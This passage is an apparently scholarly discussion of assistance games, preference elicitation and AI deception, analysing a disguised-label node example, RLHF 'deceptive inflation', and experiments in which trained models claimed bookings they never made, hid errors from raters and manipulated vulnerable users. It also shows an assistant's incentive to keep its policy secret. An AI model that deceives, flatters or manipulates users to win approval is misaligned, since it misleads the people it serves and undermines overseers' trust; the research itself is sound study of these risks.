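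This result suits the naive human, who doesn't have to teach the assistant anything and gives up nothing by taking what she likes. Viappiani and Boutilier later showed that the result is robust to some kinds of error in her choices. *qEUBO* (2023) found that the best offer is still a good question when her errors follow a logistic pattern. However, the offer is best only for one further decision, so the result does not guarantee the best sequence of trays.

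Finding the best tray can be slow when there are many options. One shortcut is to fill it one option at a time, always adding the one that most increases its value as an offer. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), which uses this shortcut to advise people on how to overturn an automated decision, notes that it achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value if the user makes no errors. This guarantee relies on each new option adding less value the more options the tray already has.

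The node game falls outside the theorem because the assistant can't choose which options the user is offered. It will later decide between a GPU node and a CPU node, but she is choosing between two CPU nodes. Suppose the assistant could replace one of them with a real GPU node, rented for a price r. Counting the 4 for type, a GPU user would get 4 now and a CPU user 4.5 on average, and the assistant would earn 10 later in either case. The pair would expect 14.25 − r, compared with 12.5 under the disguise and 13 − c if the assistant asked. A real GPU node is therefore better than the disguise at any price below 1.75. Below 1.25, it is better than even a free question, because a GPU user gets the node she wants.

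### Changing what she can do

Assistants can also change more than a menu. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies an assistant that shapes the surroundings where a person acts. At the start of each episode, the assistant commits to a policy, and the person sees it and plans her best response. If the assistant's job is to unlock doors, for example, its policy determines the maze she has to walk through. The assistant doesn't know where she wants to go, but it can learn from the route she takes. The doors really are open or locked, so she has no false beliefs about them.

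Suppose the human responds optimally, the assistant can give her actions any effects it likes, and it learns what she would do in every state. The paper's Theorem 2 shows that there is then some environment in which her response in a single episode is consistent only with her true rewards, apart from their scale and zero point, which don't affect what she should do. But the right environment depends on those rewards, which the assistant doesn't know, so it can use one episode to test whether a particular guess is correct.

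The paper therefore gives the assistant a method that takes several episodes:

1. Find the reward functions that are consistent with all her responses so far.
2. Pick one of them using a random rule.
3. Adopt the policy that would be best if that guess were right.
4. Observe her response and rule out any reward functions that conflict with it.

The assistant always does what would be best under its current guess, so it never chooses a bad maze just to learn from it. The average loss per episode falls to zero if the human breaks ties at random and if every guess that leads to a bad joint plan can also lead her to respond in a way that contradicts it. Without the second condition, the assistant could settle on a wrong guess that her behaviour never contradicted.

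In the main experiment, a simulated person moved a cart around a grid of 49 cells to collect three rewards, and the assistant could unlock two doors at a time. An assistant that changed the maze between episodes soon did much better than one that had seen only her response to the first maze. In another test, she made random errors and the assistant saw only the path she took. Watching more journeys through the same maze improved its estimate, but watching journeys through new mazes improved it much more. Kleine Büning and colleagues averaged these results over only 5 and 10 runs, but they fit the earlier point that a person who rarely errs reveals little by facing the same choice again.

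### Learning a shared code

If the assistant can neither ask nor change her options, the two might still develop a code through repeated play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues worked out how quickly the pair can do this, comparing their earnings with a fraction 1 − 1/e of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over T rounds. Without any prior agreement, the total shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks at least about as fast as 1/T^(1/4). Halving that bound takes about 16 times as many rounds.

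The pair can learn faster if they agree beforehand on a table that matches sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant. When the plan changes, she signals the new policy with the matching sequence. The total shortfall then grows like the square root of T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and halving the bound on the average takes only about 4 times as many rounds. But this requires advance agreement, which is what makes such codes implausible.

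Even without the table, the human has a demanding role. In each round, she has to run an algorithm that computes a plan for both players from all her past preferences. She then has to carry out her half, even if it tells her to take something she likes less, which a naive human will not do. The assistant has the simpler task of tracking which response to each of her possible actions has been earning the most reward. Her algorithm rarely changes the plan, which gives the assistant time to learn the best responses to it.

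Her preferences may change from round to round, but the changes can't depend on what the two have done so far. That rules out a woman who tires of coffee after drinking it for a week. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that if preferences can react to past play, there are games in which no learning method ever catches up with the best fixed pair. In one such game, with three possible preferences and two human actions, the two players can fall short by at least a sixth of the maximum reward per round, however long they play.

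## Whether the human can trust what she is shown

If an assistant asks the woman whether she prefers GPU nodes, she knows that she is answering a question, but if it disguises a CPU node as a GPU node, she may act on a false belief. The disguise may mislead her less if she knows that the assistant makes some labels false, because she can allow for that.

### Calibrated beliefs

Emmons and colleagues show in Proposition 2.2 that a human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world, even if the assistant interferes with what she sees. If her beliefs are calibrated, then, for example, the things she considers 70 per cent likely are true 70 per cent of the time.

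The proof treats the assistant as part of the human's surroundings. It expands the state of the world to include everything that has happened so far, everything the assistant has observed and the assistant's latest action. Because she knows the assistant's policy, she knows how likely each expanded state is to lead to the next. So she faces the ordinary problem of one person with a partial view of the world, and she can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each state. The proof assumes nothing about what the assistant's actions do, so it covers actions that interfere with what she sees.

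In the node example, suppose half of all pairs have one GPU node and one CPU node, and the other half have two CPU nodes. If the filter is always on, every pair appears to have one of each, and the apparent GPU node is real half the time. A woman who knows this will correctly give the label a 50 per cent chance of being true. Interference leaves her less sure than an accurate display would, but it doesn't make her wrong on average, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception".

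A user cannot read the policy of a large neural network, but the result also holds if she only has a calibrated probability distribution over the policies the assistant might have. If the assistant changes its policy between games, she needs to know its first policy and the rule by which it changes.

But a calibrated distribution is right only on average across assistants. Suppose one assistant in ten uses the filter, and she doesn't know whether hers does. At first she gives a GPU label a 91 per cent chance of being true, which is correct for assistants in general, but if hers uses the filter, the chance is 50 per cent. Each pair that looks mixed doubles the odds that her assistant uses the filter, from 1:9 at the start to 16:9 after four such pairs. She can learn from this, but only if she notices that she never sees two CPU nodes and realises that this suggests a filter.

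A human who observes naively never considers whether the labels are false. But Proposition 5.2 requires only that she act naively, which means picking whatever looks best to her now. She can do that even if she knows exactly how often the labels are false.

### How many labels can be false

The disguise works on a woman who knows the policy if she thinks an apparent GPU node is likely enough to be real. Let q be that probability, and suppose the display truthfully names the brand of the other node. If the apparent GPU node is false, it is a CPU node of the brand not named. With payoffs of 4 for the right type and 1 for the right brand, two kinds of user might not respond as the assistant intends:

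- A GPU user who likes the named brand gets 1 from the CPU node and expects 4q from the apparent GPU node. She takes the apparent GPU node only if q is above 1/4.
- A CPU user who prefers the other brand gets 4 from the CPU node and expects 5(1 − q) from the apparent GPU node. She takes the CPU node only if q is above 1/5.

Everyone else responds as intended whenever q is above 0. The assistant can therefore reliably infer the human's type from her choice only if q is above 1/4.

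This limits how often it can use the filter. Let m be the share of mixed pairs and d the share of the remaining pairs that the assistant disguises. Suppose it picks at random which of the two CPU nodes to disguise, and the CPU nodes in mixed pairs are equally often Intel and AMD. Then

q = m / (m + d(1 − m)),

which is above 1/4 when

d < 3m / (1 − m).

If more than a quarter of pairs are mixed, the assistant can disguise all the others and she will still respond as intended, even though she knows exactly what it is doing. If only a tenth are mixed, it has to disguise fewer than a third of the others to get the same response. If it always disguised the Intel node, that limit would fall from a third to a sixth, because a GPU label beside an AMD node would be false more often.

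An assistant that exceeds the limit also makes the true labels useless. Suppose a tenth of node pairs are mixed and the assistant disguises all the rest, so q is 0.1. A human who knows this ignores the labels and chooses by brand. When both nodes are CPU nodes, she and the assistant do as well as they would with an accurate display. When one is a GPU node, she often passes over the node she wants and the assistant learns nothing about her type, so their expected total falls from 14.25 to 7.5.

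| What she knows | Share of CPU pairs disguised | Average gain per game over an accurate display |
|---|---|---|
| Takes labels at face value | All | 4.05 |
| Knows the policy | Just under one third | About 1.35 |
| Knows the policy | All | −0.68 |

Slivkins's planner, who sends visitors to an untried restaurant, faces the same kind of limit, because the visitors follow the advice only while it is good often enough. But the table also shows that when mixed pairs are rare, the assistant earns three times as much reward with a woman who doesn't know its policy. An assistant that maximised their shared reward would have a reason to keep the policy from her.

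### Whether the disguise is deception

Published definitions of deception differ on whether it requires intent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) borrows a definition from Park and colleagues, who call deception the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that this definition does not require the AI to have beliefs or goals. That makes it useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled someone.

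*AI Deception* (2025) also sets intent aside and considers whether a signal leads the receiver to form incorrect beliefs and act in a way that benefits the AI. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a definition adapted from psychology, which requires a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the AI considers false.

The filter meets all three definitions if the woman believes the labels. She regularly believes that she has a GPU node when she has a CPU node. Her choice benefits the assistant because it shares her reward. The filter's only effect is to produce false labels, so an assistant that switches it on for that effect is making a deliberate attempt to give her a false belief. None of the definitions makes an exception for false beliefs that benefit the person who holds them.

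The definitions fit much less well if she knows the policy. With half of all pairs mixed and the filter always on, she gives the GPU label a 50 per cent chance of being true. The assistant has no private information in this game, so it has no better estimate. It has concealed a fact from her, but it hasn't given her a belief it considers false. "Interference" is therefore a fair word when she knows the policy, while "deception" is the right word when she observes naively, even though she sees the same display in both cases.

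### Assistants trained on approval

Much of the worry about AI deception concerns systems that learn from people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. The AI is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. Lang and colleagues studied what happens when the raters see only part of what the AI did.

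In that case, training favours whichever policy looks best to the raters. Let J be a policy's true expected reward and J_obs the reward that raters expect on average, given what they see. The two differ by the raters' mistakes:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which they overestimate the reward and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it.

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the truly optimal one but is worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in E⁺ "deceptive inflation" and the fall in E⁻ "overjustification". They prove in Theorem 4.5 that at least one must occur if the state of the world fully determines what the raters see.

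Hiding error messages is an example of deceptive inflation. An AI agent can install software normally or in a way that suppresses any error. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5, and that installation succeeds half the time. Installing normally is then worth 0 on average, and hiding errors is worth −0.5. A hidden failure leaves an empty log. A rater who sees one thinks there is a probability h that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried, which is worth 0. She therefore values an empty log at −5h, and her ratings average 2 − 2.5h when the agent hides errors. This is higher than her average for normal installation whenever h is below 0.8. At h = 0.2, it is 1.5.

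The example of overjustification also involves a log. By default, a successful installation logs no message, and the human would rather not read a long log. If she tends to assume that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns in training to produce the long log anyway. She learns more about what it did, but she is worse off.

A rater who knew the policy would not make these mistakes on average. If she knew that the agent always hid failures, she would set h to 1 and value the policy at −0.5, its true worth. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J whenever the rater knows the policy and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, though they call this case unrealistic. With such a rater, the agent would have no incentive to hide errors. In the node game, the same knowledge only limits how often the assistant can use the filter, and imposes no limit when mixed pairs are common.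 The node assistant needs the woman's choice to depend on her type, which can happen without her overestimating anything.

Training could also take into account that raters see only part of what happened. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that was given the rater's beliefs. The adapted version found the optimal policy in three of the simulations, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was not enough to determine what the rater wanted.

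### What the experiments found

Two experiments from 2024 looked for this behaviour in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After the models were trained, evaluators approved their programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though correctness barely improved. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent.

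Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in the code. During training, the code cut most stories too short for the model to find the answer, and the reward model was not given the story. In one experiment, they fixed these problems and used a model that could read whole stories, and accuracy rose along with the training reward. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen's team replied that developers often shorten texts in training, and that people in a hurry cannot check long articles either. The original results still fit the theory of Lang and colleagues, since a judge that cannot see the story can reward only what sounds right, but they are weak evidence about training in which the judge can see it.

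Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asked for a ticket and the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination.

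In another scenario, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they were just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Adding safety training or filtering the data with another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

All of these users were language models, and the experimenters had designed some of them to be gullible. The experiment shows what such feedback can teach a model, but not how many real users give it. A milder form of the problem has occurred in a real product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users too much. It also cites earlier research which found that models flatter partly because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with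 them.

### A good motive and a false label

The booking assistant and the node assistant both give a person a false account of the world. The booking assistant gains approval but leaves its user without a ticket. The node assistant learns the woman's preferences, and she ends up better off by her own standards. Emmons and colleagues conclude from cases like hers that not all interference is inherently bad.

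That conclusion is correct within the game, where the assistant's only aim is her reward. Outside it, a user who discovers a false label can't work out from the label alone why it was there, and an explanation from the AI may not help either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad, the reasoning was heavily distorted towards justifying whatever training had rewarded. A model that had learned to mislead people for approval might sincerely say it did so for their own good. If developers allow false displays whenever the motive is good, they need a way to check the motive that doesn't rely on the system's own account.

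Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could be open about when they interfere and let users override the interference. In the node game, admitting the disguise before the human chooses would defeat it, but the assistant could admit it immediately afterwards and let her swap nodes before the job starts. She would then get her favourite brand, and the assistant would still know her type.

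This version also removes the 1/4 threshold, provided she counts the swap as part of the same decision. A GPU user will then try an apparent GPU node however rarely the label is true, because if it is false she can still have whichever CPU node she prefers. But she has to read an explanation and perhaps change her choice, which probably takes as much of her attention as answering "GPU or CPU?" would have.

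### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and does. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

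The disguised node conflicts with both of these values. The assistant is untruthful about what it has done to the display, and the woman loses a choice between brands that she would have made herself. The false label helps the assistant learn what she wants, so it could try to defend the disguise as faithful to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. But the updated Spec describes another way to learn this, in a new section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. A record of the nodes she chose for earlier jobs might reveal her type without a disguise or a question.

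OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect these aims, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. CNA also likens the update to rival developer Anthropic's approach of guiding its models with a written constitution.

In the node game, it is possible to calculate what a strict rule against false labels would cost. Suppose both nodes are CPU nodes and the woman takes labels at face value, which is when the disguise earns most. The disguise then falls 0.5 short of the best possible total, a question c and an accurate display alone 5. An assistant that may not use false labels picks the better of the two honest methods, so the rule costs the pair

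min(c, 5) − 0.5

if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. If a question reduces their total by 1, the rule costs them 0.5. It costs them the full 4.5 only if a question is so burdensome that the assistant would do better to guess.

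## Human error as a separate reason to withhold information

An assistant that already knows what the woman wants can still have a reason to keep true information from her if she makes mistakes, because some true information can lead her to make more of them. The reason was different in the node game, where she made no mistakes and the false label helped the assistant learn from her choice.

### A human who errs

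Emmons and colleagues model such a person as Boltzmann-rational. If option a offers her an expected reward of Q(a), she picks it with probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)),

where the sum runs over all her options and β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she would pick at random, and as β grows she becomes more and more likely to pick the best option. With two options whose rewards differ by g, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βg)). At β = 1, she is right 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1 and 98 per cent of the time if it is 4.

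The formula is also known as the multinomial logit model and, for choices between two options, the Bradley–Terry model, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as still the standard model of the people whose judgements train AI systems.

The Boltzmann formula for human choice can be justified in more than one way. *LESS is More* (2020) starts from an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The formula follows if an option's appeal also grows exponentially with its reward. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming only that a person settles for an average reward within some margin of the best, with a wider margin giving a lower β.

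Luce's axiom leads to what *LESS is More* calls the duplicates problem. Suppose she likes a dark roast and a light roast equally and takes each half the time. With a second, identical cup of the light roast on offer, the formula gives each cup a probability of one third, so it predicts that she will take the light roast two-thirds of the time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broader objection that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to choose well.

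The naive human always takes her favourite but may reveal too little by doing so. The Boltzmann-rational human gives full weight to what the assistant will learn from her, because Q(a) in Definition 6.1 of Emmons and colleagues includes all the discounted reward she expects from that point on, given both players' policies. She is therefore quite likely to give up a little reward now for a large gain later, though she sometimes fails to.

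### A manual page or a short summary

In Example 6.2, a woman is about to run a terminal command with one of two flags, which are settings that change what the command does. The worse flag is worth 0 to her, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7. Either flag may be the better one, and all four cases are equally likely.

The assistant can show her either the full manual page, from which she learns which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, from which she learns only which flag is better. The two options differ only in what she learns, so showing the summary counts as interference. Neither player has private information, and the assistant has nothing to learn about her preferences.

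A human who never errs takes the better flag after reading either page and gets 4 on average. At β = 1, the summary leaves her comparing an expected 4 with 0. She picks the better flag 98.2 per cent of the time, which is worth 3.928. With the manual, she compares 7 with 0 half the time and almost never gets it wrong. The other half of the time she compares 1 with 0, and then she picks the wrong flag 27 per cent of the time. Her average is

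½ × 7 × 0.9991 + ½ × 1 × 0.7311 = 3.862,

so the assistant should show her the summary.

At β = 0.1, the manual is better because she is right more often with it when more is at stake, although she is right no more often overall. With the summary, she is right 60 per cent of the time, whatever is at stake. With the manual, she is right 67 per cent of the time when the better flag is worth 7 and 52 per cent when it is worth 1.

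| β | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.25 | 3.26 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 3.862 | 3.928 |
| 3 | 3.976 | 4.000 |
| No errors | 4 | 4 |

The two pages are equally good at a β of about 0.77. The summary is better above that value, by at most 0.09, and the manual is better below it, by as much as 0.34. An assistant that knows nothing about how reliable she is therefore risks less by showing her the manual.

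### Why detail can invite mistakes

Detail about the size of a gap makes some decisions clearer and others closer. With two options, her choice earns her on average

g / (1 + exp(−βg))

more than the worse option would. Plotted against g, this curve bends upwards until βg reaches about 2.4 and downwards after that. Where it bends upwards, she does better on average with a mixture of large and small gaps than with a medium gap every time, so the detail helps her. Where it bends downwards, the detail hurts.

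At the turning point she picks correctly about 92 per cent of the time. She should have the detail if she would be right less often than that for every gap it might reveal, as with the flags at β = 0.1. She is better off without it if she would be right more often than that for every gap, as with the flags at β = 3. At β = 1, one gap falls on each side of the turning point, so the full calculation is needed to decide.

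Emmons and colleagues prove two general results about single decisions with any number of options. Proposition E.1 states that if β is positive but small enough, the human does at least as well with any signal as without it. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so no signal matters. As β rises from 0, her expected reward at first grows at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards across her options. A signal can raise the average of this variance but never lower it. With the summary, the rewards are 4 and 0, so the variance is 4. With the manual, the variance is 12.25 or 0.25, for an average of 6.25.

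Proposition E.2 covers signals that reveal how much better the best option is but never change which option is best. If β is large enough, the person does at least as well without such a signal, and strictly better if the signal would change the gaps between her options. The inequality in the printed statement points the other way, but the proof and surrounding discussion establish this direction. A signal that sometimes widens a gap must at other times narrow it, and a reliable person makes nearly all her mistakes where the gap is narrowest. At β = 3, she loses an average of 0.024 to mistakes with the manual and about 0.00002 with the summary.

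In this model, only people who choose fairly reliably can do better without the detail, so those who choose most erratically should always get it. These results go against the intuition that a confused person needs a simpler page.

Proposition 6.3 extends the example to every reliability level β above 0. For each one, there is a game without private information in which the best assistant for a human with that β interferes at both the action level and the policy level. The proof uses the fact that only the product of β and the rewards affects her choices. At β = 0.1, the summary becomes the better page again if the better flag is worth 10 or 70 instead of 1 or 7. She then earns 39.3 with the summary and 38.6 with the manual.

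This is consistent with Theorem 4.2, because the theorem assumes that the human plays optimally. An optimal human could read the manual and then act as if she had seen only the summary, but the Boltzmann-rational human cannot ignore the size of the gap. Free messages removed the need for the disguise in the node game, but they do not help her here, because she has nothing to tell the assistant and, after reading the manual, already knows everything it could tell her.

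### How much is at stake

With two options, the average loss from her mistakes is g/(1 + exp(βg)), which is never more than about 0.28/β. Withholding detail can only prevent mistakes, so it cannot gain her more than that. At β = 1 the limit is about 0.28, and the summary gains her 0.07, or less than 2 per cent of what she gets. By comparison, the disguise in the node game raised the pair's total from 6 to 10.5.

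The summary is also much easier to defend than the disguise, because it contains nothing false and the assistant can keep the benefit even while telling her that the summary leaves out the size of the difference.

*Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho et al., 2026) gives another example of the same effect, with an even smaller loss. A person chooses between two actions, and her odds of picking the better one double with each extra unit of difference in reward. In half of all cases, one action is better by 4. In the rest, the other action is better by 5 or 3, with equal probability. Her expected reward is 3.761 if she learns the exact case and 3.765 if she can't tell the 5 from the 3.

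Their main results concern a different sort of sender, an online platform that wants its users to take a particular action whether or not it suits them. The platform does best by grouping the most suitable options under one badge. If its users are less rational, it should put fewer options under the badge and describe more of them individually. A badge that only just persuades a perfectly rational user persuades an erratic one about half the time, so the platform gains by making the badge a stronger sign of suitability. This advice resembles Proposition E.1, but the platform follows it for its own benefit.

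Emmons and colleagues also argue informally that the summary is preferable because a manual page is complicated and people may misread it. The formula does not account for this difficulty. Under it, people would make mistakes 27 per cent of the time whether they read fifty pages of documentation or a one-line note saying that flag 1 is better by exactly 1. The formula better describes someone who is careless when little is at stake than someone who struggles with a long text.

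*Optimal Attention Management* (2020) models that struggle more directly. Its agent finds it takes effort to pay attention, and she decides how much of the available information to take in. A sender who only wants to help her decide well may still withhold some of it, so that she concentrates on the most important issues instead of minor ones. This is probably closer to why people write summaries of manual pages.

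### Hiding products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the assistant does have private information. There are five products, each with two attributes, and a product's value is the sum of the two. Each attribute is a random number between 0 and 1. The woman can see one attribute, such as how a product looks, but only the assistant can check the other, such as how long it will last.

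The assistant may hide up to four products. The woman then picks among the rest by the Boltzmann formula, using only the attribute she can see. She takes what she sees at face value, so she treats a hidden product as worthless and never picks it. A shrewder human would sometimes pick a hidden product. For example, if the assistant has checked all five products and hidden all but the most durable, and that one scores below about 0.08 on looks, she would do better to pick a hidden product at random.

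Under Proposition 7.2, once the assistant has decided how many products to hide, it should hide those with the lowest durability scores, whatever the value of β, counting any it hasn't checked as 0.5. The assistant knows nothing about looks, so from its point of view the human is equally likely to pick any product left visible, and the best it can do is maximize the average durability of those products.

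The experimenters ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting. In one set, the assistant could check two products and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. When β was low, the woman chose almost at random, and the assistant did best to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As β rose and she became more reliable, hiding that many did more harm because it wasted the information she could see for herself.

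In the extreme cases, it is possible to calculate the rewards exactly. Suppose she never errs, the assistant has checked every product, and m of d products stay visible. The best looks among m products average m/(m + 1), and the m highest durability scores out of d average (2d − m + 1)/(2(d + 1)). She therefore expects

m/(m + 1) + (2d − m + 1)/(2(d + 1)).

Similar calculations give the other rows of this table for five products.

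| Human | Products the assistant has checked | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 5 | 1.333 | 1.383 | 1.417 | 1.417 | 1.333 |
| Never errs | 2 | 1.333 | 1.352 | 1.333 | 1.292 | 1.208 |
| Never errs | 0 | 1.333 | 1.300 | 1.250 | 1.167 | 1.000 |
| Picks at random | 2 | 1.000 | 1.052 | 1.083 | 1.125 | 1.208 |

In the first row, hiding nothing leaves the decision to the woman, and hiding four products leaves it to the assistant. Each knows one of the two attributes, so they do equally well alone, and they do better if the assistant hides two or three products and she chooses from the rest. If they could tell each other everything they knew, they would expect 1.477, and hiding products gets them a little over halfway from what either would expect alone to that figure.

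She makes no mistakes in that row, so human error can't be the reason for hiding products. The assistant hides them to pass on what it knows, as it did with the CUDA versions. Her mistakes do affect how many it should hide. With two products checked, the best number to hide rises from one if she never makes mistakes to four if she picks at random.

An assistant that has checked no products has no reason to hide any. In the third row, each hidden product lowers the reward, and the simulation found the same pattern for a woman who errs. Emmons and colleagues present this as consistent with Theorem 4.2, but the theorem assumes an optimal human, and the manual page shows that an assistant without private information can gain by withholding detail from a human who errs. Hiding products fails simply because the assistant can't tell good products from bad and is as likely to remove her best option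 as her worst.

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, found a similar advantage in sharing the decision. In their model, an algorithm and a human each rank the same items with some random error. The algorithm shows her its top few, and she picks the one she ranks highest. Even if the two are equally accurate, she is often most likely to pick the best item when the algorithm shows her more than one item but not all of them. But if the algorithm's order influences her ranking, the two together do worse than the algorithm would alone.

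### Tests with people

Real people can also do better with fewer options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 participants played a game about fighting wildfires on a grid. An AI agent scored each possible move, and the system let the player choose only among the moves that scored close to the best one. A single parameter set how close they had to be.

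With this help, participants scored about 30 per cent more than participants who played alone. They also beat the AI agent by more than 2 per cent, although the agent was much better than unaided players. Leaving people some choice was therefore better than deciding for them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing slips and how much from the agent's better judgement. The forbidden squares stayed on the screen in a faded colour, so a designer may be able to get the benefit of hiding products without hiding them.

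Extra information can also lower people's accuracy. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) compared decisions that people made with and without help from a machine-learning model. People classifying emails as legitimate or fraudulent were right about 79 per cent of the time on their own and 76 per cent when they saw the model's prediction. But when people sorted blurry or noisy images into 16 categories, seeing a list of likely categories raised their accuracy from about 77 to 85 per cent.

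The harm on the emails may come from people following the model's predictions when they are wrong. It probably has little to do with narrow gaps between options. As with the manual page, the remedy is to give people the information only where it is likely to improve their decision. For each case, Giacchetta and colleagues estimated how much the prediction would reduce the chance of a mistake, and showed it only if the estimate was positive and high enough to fit a limit on how many predictions they could show. At its best, this policy raised accuracy on the emails to about 81 per cent.

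They then tested the policy on 545 new participants, some of whom decided for themselves when to see the prediction. On the images, people did better when the policy determined the timing, getting 80 per cent correct compared with 77 per cent. On the emails there was no reliable difference. In the Boltzmann model, whether a person asked for information makes no difference. It seemed to matter on the emails, where participants followed 96 per cent of the predictions they had asked for but only 85 per cent of those the policy had shown them.

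## People who do not yet know what they like

The woman in the earlier examples knew her own tastes, and only the assistant had to learn them. Suppose instead that there are two drinks, one she knows well and one she has never tasted. The familiar drink is worth 0.5 to her. The new one is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.4.

If she is naive, she takes the familiar drink every time because she expects it to be better by 0.1, ignoring what she could learn by trying the new one. Trying it once loses her 0.1 on average, but with probability 0.4 she discovers that it is worth 0.5 more than her usual drink, so she gains an average of 0.2 in every later round. The trial is worthwhile even if she will have only one more drink afterward, and with ten more its average net gain is 1.9.

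Her choice also misleads an assistant that assumes she knows her tastes. A woman who knew that she loved the new drink would take it, so the assistant concludes that she doesn't love it and never offers it. But every naive woman in her position makes the same choice, whether or not she would love the new drink, so the chance that she would love it is still 40 per cent.

An assistant that understood this could serve her the new drink once, even though she had asked for the usual one. If she liked it, she would ask for it the next day. A false label like the one in the node game would keep her from learning whether she likes the new drink, because she has to know which drink she is tasting.

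### The assistive bandit

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a robot that helps in this way. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options, or "arms", that pay random rewards at unknown average rates. The name comes from slot machines. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human asks for an arm, based on the arms and rewards she has seen so far.
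2. The robot sees her request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. She sees which arm it pulled and what reward she got. The robot never sees the reward.

The pair tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the total expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time.

A woman who already knows her tastes is easy to help, even if she makes random mistakes. The robot can simply pull the arm she has asked for most often. If there are two arms whose average rewards differ by g, and she asks for the better one with a fixed probability f above one half, Proposition 1 limits the total regret to

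g / (√f − √(1 − f))².

With g = 0.5 and f = 0.9, the pair loses at most 1.25 in total, however long it plays. In an ordinary bandit, where the player must learn which arm is best, every method has some cases in which its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same robot can fail with a woman who is still learning what she likes. Chan and colleagues proved this for a greedy learner, who always asks for the arm that looks best from the rewards so far, in a bandit with one known arm and one unknown arm. In the example of the two drinks, she asks for the familiar drink, the robot serves it, and neither of them ever learns what the other drink is like. They lose an average of 0.2 per round for as long as they play.

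By Proposition 2, a different robot can help her and any other human who most often requests the arm with the best average so far. The robot makes her try every arm repeatedly, at increasingly long intervals, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most often. Her averages approach the true values, her requests settle on the best arm, and the average regret per round falls to zero. She doesn't need foresight because the robot does all the exploring, but she has to accept that it will sometimes override her requests.

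### What staying or switching reveals

The robot can learn much more from some simple strategies. Suppose each pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0. A woman who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same arm again after a 1 and a different arm, chosen at random, after a 0.

By herself she does badly. If one arm pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, she leaves the good arm after one pull in five and the bad arm after three in five. In the long run she spends a quarter of her time on the bad arm and loses an average of 0.1 per round, and she never improves.

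When a robot pulls the arms for her, it can infer every reward from the same habit. The reward was 1 if she asks for the arm the robot has just pulled, and 0 if she asks for any other. The robot can therefore run the best available bandit method instead of pulling the arms she asks for. Chan and colleagues proved in Proposition 5 that this human-robot pair can match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit.

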